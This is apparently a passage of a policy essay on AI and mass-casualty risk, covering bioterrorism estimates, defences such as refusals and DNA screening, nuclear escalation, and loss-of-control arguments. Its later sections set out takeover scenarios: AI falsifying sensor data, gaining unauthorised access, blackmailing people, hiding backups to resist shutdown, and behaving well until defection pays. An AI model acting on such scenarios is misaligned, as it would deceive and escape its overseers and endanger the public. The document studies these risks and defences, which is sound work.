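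So a cyberattack would probably have to disable several essential services at once, over a large area and for weeks, to kill as many people as even a modest epidemic. This would most likely happen if the attack damaged equipment that takes months to replace. An attack could also release chemicals from an industrial plant, but the number of deaths would depend on what was stored there and how many people lived nearby.

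### Novices, experts and new agents

AI could let more novices attempt attacks, make experts more capable, or help someone design a wholly new agent. The public debate is mostly about novices, who would probably try to make a pathogen or toxin that already exists, Digi24 reports. Chan and colleagues, who review the field, judge that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, and that lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back.

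Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, worries more about organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. AI could help their researchers find genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. She thinks AI would amplify the expertise these organisations already have, not remove the need for it. Enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek account of the same Guardian article, adds that she considers this the most serious concern today.

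Some technical evidence supports her. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks, a bioengineer says the biggest change when scientists use AI to design proteins that bind to a target is that more of the designs work in practice. That saves laboratory time, which helps only people who have a laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that states gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms because states have the specialists and equipment to act on it. Insiders at legitimate laboratories are a further problem because they are already past many of the checks.

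The case for worrying about expert organisations is weakest on motive, because an epidemic could spread to their own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and a government has its own population to consider. Lentzos is persuasive that AI will help skilled teams sooner than unskilled individuals, but those teams may not want to start an epidemic, and a skilled individual with a grudge may be more dangerous.

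Wholly new biological agents are further off. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. AI-designed viruses do exist, but they infect only bacteria. A dangerous new pathogen would need several traits at once, including the ability to multiply in people, pass between them and escape their immune systems. A contributor to War on the Rocks thinks that today's tools let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but not invent new ones. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, also considers the added risk from today's chatbots fairly limited. According to Enikos.gr's *New York Times* article, which cites him, the greater danger comes from systems trained directly on DNA and other biological data.

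### Righetti's estimate

Righetti tried to quantify the risk of one to five people deliberately starting an epidemic. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents, so his result is closer to a lower bound for overall biological risk.

He starts with the number of people who could afford the equipment, then multiplies it by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. That gives the yearly chance that somebody releases a working virus. He multiplies this by the chance that the virus causes an epidemic and by the number of deaths if it does.

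For the case with AI, he imagines bad results in two tests. In one, AI raises from 1% to 11% the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the other, AI enables such graduates to write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science graduates | Everyone else |
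| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Could also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
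| Yearly chance of a release, without AI | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Yearly chance of a release, with AI | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The last two rows multiply Righetti's central estimates. They add up to a yearly chance of a release of about 0.8% without AI and 5.6% with it. He thinks about one release in five would cause an epidemic, because the attacker might choose a virus that doesn't spread well between people, or the authorities might stop it. That makes the yearly chance of an epidemic roughly 0.15% without AI and 1.1% with it. His simulations, which allow for the uncertainty in each number, give 0.15% and 1.05%, and he rounds the second figure to 1.0% in his summary. With AI, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would rise from about 1.5% to about 10%.

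Without AI, about three quarters of the risk comes from people with PhDs, which fits Lentzos's emphasis on expertise. With AI, most of it comes from science graduates, because there are so many of them. AI's help with planning doesn't visibly change the share who overcome the practical obstacles. It stays at 26%, because Righetti assumes that the help roughly offsets the lower natural ability of the extra people who now get that far.

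Righetti estimates that AI would raise expected deaths by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. These figures are averages over many imaginary years, nearly all of which would have no epidemic. Dividing each by the matching annual chance of an epidemic (0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it) implies about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, but Righetti's stated input is 2.5 million. The two differ because the 2,000 is the middle result of his simulations. Multiplying his central estimates would give about 3,750 deaths a year without AI and 26,000 with it.

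Either way, the epidemic he has in mind would kill 2.5 million people and be among the worst disasters of recent decades, but a global catastrophe would need about 320 times as many deaths.

Some inputs matter more than others:

| Change to the estimate without AI | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 |
| Graduates' success in the laboratory rises to 10% | Under 10,000 |
| Graduates who would try rise to 1 per million | Under 33,000 |
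| Both of these together | Over 100,000 |
| AI helps in the laboratory and with planning | 14,000 |
| AI also helps to discover new viruses | 52,000 |

The effects of skill and intent multiply, so raising both has a far larger effect than raising either one alone. The last row shows why people worry about new agents, even though these are further off. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill an average of 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

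The estimate of deaths per epidemic is uncertain because historical averages depend on a few enormous outbreaks. Most of the estimates Righetti compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, and the expected deaths would drop in proportion. His overall estimate for the case with AI ranges from about 1,000 to 305,000 deaths a year.

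Two sets of headline figures are in circulation. The web page summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise in yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths. In the full report, 0.1% and 0.6% are the median answers of the 11 people who reviewed the estimate. The full report cites work from September 2025, but the web page has no date, so it isn't clear which set is later. Righetti's published workings support the higher set.

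### Do more capable people mean more attacks?

The risk of an attack can grow more slowly than the number of people able to make a virus. In Righetti's figures, that number rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because the people who gain the ability are less likely to try than the PhDs.

Even the sevenfold rise includes a guess about motive. Righetti doubles the share of graduates and of everyone else who would try, because he assumes that better odds of success attract more people. Without the doubling, the same calculation would give about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from this guess, which no test of a model can check.

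The estimate also depends on how much AI would help a very small number of people. Righetti's rates imply that fewer than three people a year worldwide make a serious attempt without AI, and about five with it, counting anyone who puts in at least a month of effort. There are reasons to doubt that these people would benefit from AI as much as the average graduate in a trial. Righetti's interviewees stressed that many lone terrorists are incompetent and make operational mistakes. Some attackers may also prefer guns, which they can use the same day. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would swap bullets for a biological weapon if he could.

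Most would-be attackers also give up early. Of those who put in a month, Righetti expects about a third to last three months and 8% to last a year. To make much difference, an AI system would therefore have to help beginners succeed within three to six months.

However, terrorism comes in waves. One widely reported attack, or even news of a frightening new virus, might inspire imitators, and past attack rates would then be a poor guide. Public records also miss plots that police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Given both problems, the number of attacks would probably grow more slowly at first than the number of people capable of them, but could grow much faster after one attack succeeded.

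### Where defenders can break the chain

The risk is the product of several factors, so halving any one of them halves the risk, and halving two cuts it to a quarter. Defenders can therefore reduce the risk substantially without a perfect barrier anywhere.

AI companies can act first, by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by watching accounts for suspicious patterns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, Hindustan Times reports, when they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to make biological weapons. Monitoring can catch some users whom refusals miss, because a single question may look innocent but someone who needs months of help leaves a long record. Anthropic has banned accounts for suspicious patterns, according to Portside, although some of the users had first found ways around its refusals.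 These safeguards are mostly voluntary, as Harvard's Belfer Center points out, and most companies don't say publicly what they do.

Open-weight models badly weaken this defence. A person who runs a model on their own computer has no account for anyone to monitor or ban, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can't recall the files either. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has nothing to reveal. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect people. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and that it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity. Because the gain was only modest, the filtering had evidently still limited the model. But many specialised tools lack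 even that protection. Of the biological AI tools that one analysis classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model the customer used, so it becomes more valuable as open-weight models improve. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. Many attackers would have to place such an order to carry out their plan. But screening is mostly voluntary, and in the United States it doesn't cover the whole private market. It may also miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm as a known one. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls. In Righetti's calculation, better screening would lower the share of people who overcome the practical obstacles. A rule that halved this share would prevent as many expected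 deaths as halving everyone's laboratory skill.

Vaccines, treatments and early detection can help after a pathogen is released, and they also help against natural epidemics. Speed matters because, if each case leads to two more, stopping an outbreak one round of infection earlier roughly halves the number of people who catch the disease. A contributor to War on the Rocks considers the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence, since AI can't yet invent new ones. A new virus would be harder to counter because nobody would have a vaccine in stock, though AI could also help scientists develop one faster.

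The equivalent for computer systems is software repair. Defenders have an advantage over doctors because engineers can copy a finished repair to every affected machine at almost no cost. They can also use AI to look for flaws before attackers do. But somebody has to install the repair, and a hospital or water company can't always switch off an old system to update it. Until it installs the repair, attackers who know about the flaw can still use it.

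## How AI could cause mass deaths that nobody intended

AI could also contribute to mass deaths that nobody intended. It could make mistakes while running something that people's lives depend on, help turn a military crisis into a war, or escape human control. Today's models are already capable of such mistakes. Most of the theory is about loss of control, which would require systems well beyond today's.

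### Mistakes in critical systems

AI models that do well at some difficult tasks still fail at some easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes leading models that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long task. Newer models may have lost some of these weaknesses. But an engineer who has watched a model solve a hard problem will naturally trust it with an easier one, and the model may fail. Testing gives only partial protection, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

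One mistake usually harms few people. A wrong dose harms one patient, and a wrongly opened valve harms those near the plant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the danger grows when many institutions rely on the same model, because their failures may then happen together. For example, 100 electricity companies might each have an AI controller with a 1% chance of failing in a severe cold spell. If the controllers are all different, about one company fails in each cold spell and its neighbours can help. If they all run the same model with the same flaw, the average is still one failure per cold spell, but the failures all come in one cold spell out of 100, when everybody loses power.

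This could kill many people only if the companies had also given the model direct control and kept no way to run the grid by hand. Even then, the harm would mostly end when engineers restored the service, as it does after a cyberattack. It is easy to imagine such a failure killing hundreds or thousands of people, but not millions.

Small errors could also add up without any single disaster. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If bad medical advice from a model killed one in a million of them each year, 700 people would die, 14 times the lowest threshold for a mass-casualty event. These deaths would be scattered across the world and might never make the news. A fair count would also include the people whom good advice saved.

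### How a crisis could become a war

During the Cold War, the great powers backed opposite sides in many smaller conflicts without going to war with each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked. The powers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, could restrain or disown the forces they backed, and knew roughly what might provoke the other side to use nuclear weapons. AI could weaken several of these protections. Autonomous weapons leave less time for decisions and make it harder for a power to restrain the forces it backs, and convincing fake videos make it harder for leaders to know what has happened.

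Kempkey and colleagues express the risk of direct escalation as the rate of smaller wars multiplied by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share in which attempts to defuse the crisis fail. They give no numbers, but to see why the last factor matters, suppose leaders defuse 95% of escalating crises and 5% end in war. If AI lowers their success rate to 90%, 10% end in war, twice as many. The number of smaller wars is also high. One widely used dataset counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

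The paper assesses only whether each factor is likely to rise or fall, so it is a weak guide to how large the effect might be. It also acknowledges that AI might help governments verify what happened and manage crises.

False alarms show why time matters. Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every warning of one is false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. An automated system that had to recommend a response within a minute might not have taken that into account, and an officer with one minute to decide might simply have accepted its advice. A government that expects its enemy's machines to fire almost instantly also has a reason to fire first.

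Two opposing automated systems could also escalate a crisis even if each worked as intended. For example, a ship's radar might lock on to a drone that is programmed to call for support. In response, a missile battery goes on alert, and one of the other side's satellites detects it. Neither side has attacked yet, and nobody chose this sequence of events. Each side can test its own system beforehand, but not how it interacts with the enemy's, which is secret. Trading algorithms can already amplify one another's moves in a similar way, but a stock exchange can suspend trading when that happens, while no equivalent authority exists to stop a confrontation between two navies.

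In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much this would prevent depends on how AI comes into the story. A 2025 study by RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) recounts:

- A government deliberately gives AI a role in nuclear decisions. Human control rules out the most dangerous version of this, in which the AI itself decides to launch.
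- AI gains unauthorised access to nuclear systems through computer networks. A promise can't stop this, although good security and physical barriers can.
- AI deceives the people who decide, with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with falsified sensor data. Human control does nothing to prevent this, because the person with the final say acts on what the screens show.

The agreement also doesn't cover conventional forces, whose clash might lead leaders to that decision. Human control therefore does little to protect against a frightened president with bad information, though it protects well against a machine that launches missiles by itself.

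A war between nuclear powers could kill many millions of people, and AI no more capable than today's could help start one. But such a war would also have other causes, so the risk from AI is only the amount by which AI makes war more likely. Nobody has a good estimate of that.

### How people could lose control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument about loss of control its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the bleakest version into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four premises:

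1. People build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from ours.
3. They gain the means to act on those goals.
4. People can't stop them.

Few people on either side think the first premise is physically impossible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips can run about two billion cycles a second. Speed isn't intelligence, but the human brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and there is no reason to think nothing can surpass it. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, relies on a weaker premise than Bostrom's superintelligence. His argument requires only systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy.

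Defenders of the argument often compare us with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people design and train AI.

The second premise rests partly on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which goals it could have. For example, making a system programmed to lose at chess more intelligent will make it better at losing, and it won't discover that it ought to win. But the thesis shows only that a very intelligent system could have bad goals, so the argument also needs a reason to expect them. Carlsmith's reason is that developers choose systems that behave well by some measure, without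 directly controlling or understanding the goals behind the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes unwanted goals almost inevitable. Their claim is much harder to defend, because strong selection against visible bad behaviour might work quite well.

A system could have the wrong goal and still be harmless. A translation program that slightly favors long words, for example, has no use for money or weapons. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats bad goals and power-seeking as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. They are linked because money, computers and continued operation are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so a system that plans far ahead might seek them without any malice, even if its developers never mentioned them. Carlsmith contrasts such a system, which would work against the people trying to stop it, with a nuclear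 accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

It would also need ways to affect the world. Carlsmith suggests a system could steal or earn money and use it to hire people, some of whom might not know or care who was paying them. It could persuade or blackmail others. Copies of the same system might cooperate more easily than people.

Switching the system off would work only if somebody noticed the problem in time and could reach every copy. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backups that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying the world's computers. A system might also behave well for years, until bad behaviour was worth the risk. In what they consider the most speculative part of their paper, Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a war would make matters worse, because governments in a hurry might give poorly tested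 systems more authority.

Carlsmith expects that early failures could be serious without ending human control, and that companies and governments would respond with recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. Similarly, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several well-known accidents, possibly by more than was sensible. The fourth premise is most plausible if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from early failures.

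According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Bengio and colleagues concluded in their report that today's models can't take control from humanity; AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In 2026, after the report appeared, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, which suggests that some of these limits are weakening.

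None of the four premises involves anyone dying. An AI system could gain power mostly peacefully, for example by selling services people want. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes people gradually losing the ability to set their own course, perhaps without any dramatic moment, because AI has shaped all their options. Deadly scenarios add a further step, in which AI kills people. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, AI releases a biological weapon in the mid-2030s and armed drones kill the survivors, Prospect reports. An AI system might do this because people were competing with it for resources or trying to switch it off, but someone can accept the four premises without accepting that ending.

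### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
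| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He arrived at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the paper's separate premises.

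The result is the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which billions of people might survive, so it is not the chance that AI kills everyone. The fourth row is more relevant to mass casualties. It gives a chance of about 14% that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. But the cost of a disaster is a poor guide to how many people it kills. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people and cost about $160 billion, roughly a sixth of $1 trillion. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion and killed more than a million Americans. AI could do $1 trillion of damage through a vast theft in which nobody died, or through an epidemic that killed many people.

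These numbers are of little use for judging the next few years. The risk won't be spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, because there is none until the systems exist. If it were, a 5% risk would come to about 0.5% in any five years, and a 10% risk to about 1%. Changing the first premise makes more sense. Certainty that people could build such systems by 2070 would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. A 20% chance that they could do so by 2030 would give 1.6%, which is still too high for a catastrophe by 2030, because all the other steps would have to fit into the time left.

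The other premises might change too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third one partly reflects having 50 years to learn to make AI safe, and there will be much less time if the systems arrive by 2030. Doubling his 40% to 80% would raise the 1.6% to 3.2%. Hubinger's estimate, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, therefore requires much more pessimistic assumptions than Carlsmith's. He would have to be almost sure that such systems will arrive soon, much more worried about whether anyone can make them safe, and confident that losing control would mean everyone died.

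### Whether multiplying premises misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can make a risk look too small. Many people are reluctant to give any claim about the future a probability above, say, 80%. They will therefore get at most 26% for an argument with six premises and 11% for one with ten, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People also find it hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had come true. If AI had already done $1 trillion of damage while seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, so the next failure should seem more likely than it does now. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, which Carlsmith thinks might add a percentage point or two to the risk.

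Using fewer premises can make a risk look too large, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But this is a weak check, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent and already knew the longer version well. He also says his estimate may be too high because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it.

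His result ranges from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points to the deeper problem that assigning probabilities requires a list of the things that could happen, and nobody has a complete list for AI. It also warns against inferring future risks only from past events. It proposes that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurers estimate the probability and cost of each one. American insurers already estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

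Carlsmith's six numbers are most useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd can say which number should be close to zero, and why.

### Slow adoption and human control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the argument. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They also expect AI to change society over decades, because once a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. In slides of the same title based on their work, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product.

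*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that people and organisations will stay in control of advanced AI, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling it. Its introduction calls AI a tool that we "can and should remain in control of", and argues that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

Some of their critics accept that adoption will be slow but don't think this settles the matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can be gradual, at least at first, and still be unlike anything that came before. Others doubt that adoption will be slow. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish argues that profit and the race between the United States and China could remove the obstacles. In the AI 2027 scenario, both countries set up special economic zones where some of the usual restrictions don't apply. Bengio and colleagues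 note that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, but the fast uptake of chatbots is only limited evidence that AI will soon be allowed to run something like a power station.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of disaster within a few years, especially disasters that require AI to run much of the economy. It is less reassuring about war, because armies adopt new weapons quickly when they are losing. People also have to choose to keep control of AI, and one careless company might give it up even if most companies kept it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose spreading defences across society, since a policy that relies on keeping AI out of the wrong hands has a single point of failure. Such defences would help against misuse even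 if adoption turned out to be fast, so showing that AI spreads quickly would not be enough to refute this part of their case.

### Why killing everyone is so difficult

RAND's 2025 study, led by Michael Vermeer, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

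| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's finding on extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too widely spread | No plausible way for AI to cause it |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive | Not possible to rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Making enough gas without anyone noticing | A true threat, but unclear how AI would help |

Vermeer writes that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout wouldn't cover all usable farmland. Pathogens are harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But his team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, so survival would depend on communities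 that had isolated themselves.

Carbon dioxide wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of some industrial gases would, because they trap far more heat. That is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year. RAND considered this scenario a possible disproof of its own hypothesis. But the gases would kill people slowly and conspicuously, so other countries would have time to notice and respond.

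Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to survive without them. The last is a serious obstacle because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If most people died, the machines would probably stop soon afterwards, so an AI system that plans ahead has a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until robots can replace them. But a system that plans badly or makes a mistake could still kill a great many people.

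The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The same share of the world's population would be about a million people. Once an AI system was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The comparison is incomplete, because the Germans had already invaded with an army and could bomb more cities, but it does show that taking control might be far easier than extermination.

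The reply also points out that RAND treated two of its three routes to nuclear use, deception and unauthorised access, as serious risks. RAND ruled out extinction from nuclear use because it expected some people to survive a nuclear winter, though others would die. The imaginary disease that leaves 800,000 survivors is a more extreme case, since it doesn't cause extinction but kills about ten times as many people as the threshold for a global catastrophe.

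Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that a case for extinction has to show that a disaster could begin and spread, and also explain why nobody could stop it and why no group of survivors could recover. A smaller disaster needs much less explanation. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, whereas a false alarm could start a nuclear war even if AI systems had none of the four things on his list.

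## What past attacks show about the difficulty of killing many people

Extremists tried to kill people with germs and poisons long before chatbots existed. Their results give a base rate, the past frequency of an event, which is a starting point for estimating its probability. The base rate for mass killing by these means is very low. The reasons matter because AI could remove only some of them.

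### How many people died

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 565 events from 1990 to 2020 in which people outside any government used, planned to use or threatened to use such weapons for ideological reasons.

| Type of weapon | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
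| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Events that involved two types of weapon appear in both rows. Biological attacks killed 19 people in 31 years, fewer than the 50 deaths in a single event that meet the lowest threshold for mass casualties. But the event count includes plots and threats, so the average of 0.15 deaths per event is a poor guide to how many people die when someone releases a pathogen.

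The chemical total comes to about 31 deaths a year worldwide, and it probably includes people killed by ordinary explosives. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq carried out 15 chlorine attacks and truck bombings, which killed 115 people according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, but truck bombs can kill people without chlorine. Chemical attacks have also become rarer, falling from a peak of 32 in 2016 to three to five a year by 2020 and 2021, according to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025).

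The Global Terrorism Database, which uses different definitions, shows similar results. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) reports 31 biological attacks in the database between 1970 and 2018, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. The injury count is higher than in the table because this period includes a 1984 mass poisoning in Oregon that made 751 people ill. Biological attacks make up about 0.02% of the terrorist events in the database, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*.

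Databases built from public reports miss many incidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and attacks, only three of which had appeared in an earlier review of the medical literature. An attack can also be mistaken for a natural outbreak. Health officials in Oregon first blamed an outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and learned about a year later that it was an attack. So small and failed attacks must be more common than the databases suggest. A deliberate epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be much harder to overlook, although people might still think it was natural.

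### Why three attackers did not kill more

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people and had the money to try. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. He turned to biological weapons after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Righetti reports an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction.

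As far as anyone knows, Aum's biological attacks hurt nobody. The cult sprayed material near an airport, two US naval bases and the parliament building, and in 1993 from a roof in Tokyo, but what it released was almost certainly harmless to people. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes a later search that found nobody who had fallen ill after the roof release. Bleek thinks that Aum would probably have failed even with a dangerous strain, because it would have faced several other obstacles. Asahara explained the failure by claiming that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

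Nerve gas worked better for the cult, killing seven people in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, where it also injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led a study of the cult in which his team interviewed imprisoned members (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012, *Aum Shinrikyo*). He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, 2011, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*).

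Even so, the $60 million led to 20 deaths from sarin, or $3 million per death. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, or roughly $300 per death. A group that only wants to kill many people has had little reason to pursue biological weapons.

The other two attackers probably didn't want mass death. The Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food in 1984, hoping to keep local people from voting in a county election. They chose an illness that rarely kills, and none of the 751 people who caught it died.

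Letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States in 2001 and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who may have wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine. He killed himself before any trial. Manheim and Lewis note that the attack depended on access to a research laboratory and experience gained there. The sender was therefore skilled, but some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which suggests that he may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

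None of the people in these cases who most wanted to kill were good at handling bacteria. The one person who was good at it seems to have had a different aim. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took Aum's failure as a sign that biological weapons are far harder to make than many people claim. Bleek, who is more cautious, thinks the cult's mistakes mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might make fewer.

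### What governments managed

Governments have killed many more people with such weapons. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of Chinese people in experiments with anthrax alone, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. Manheim and Lewis attribute an outbreak that infected thousands of people and killed at least 82 to Rhodesia's biological weapons programme in the late 1970s, although some researchers think the outbreak was natural. The Iraqi government killed up to 5,000 people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988.

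Money explains only part of the difference. Righetti gives these estimates of what each programme spent:

| Programme | Spending |
| --- | --- |
| South Africa | $30 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo (including chemical weapons) | $60 million |
| Iraq | $80 million |
| United States | $700 million |
| Soviet Union | $35 billion |

Aum spent about as much as two of these governments did. But governments have advantages that AI doesn't give a group like Aum. They don't have to hide from their own police, they can keep a team together for decades, and they have air forces to deliver the weapons. Unit 731 also had prisoners who couldn't escape.

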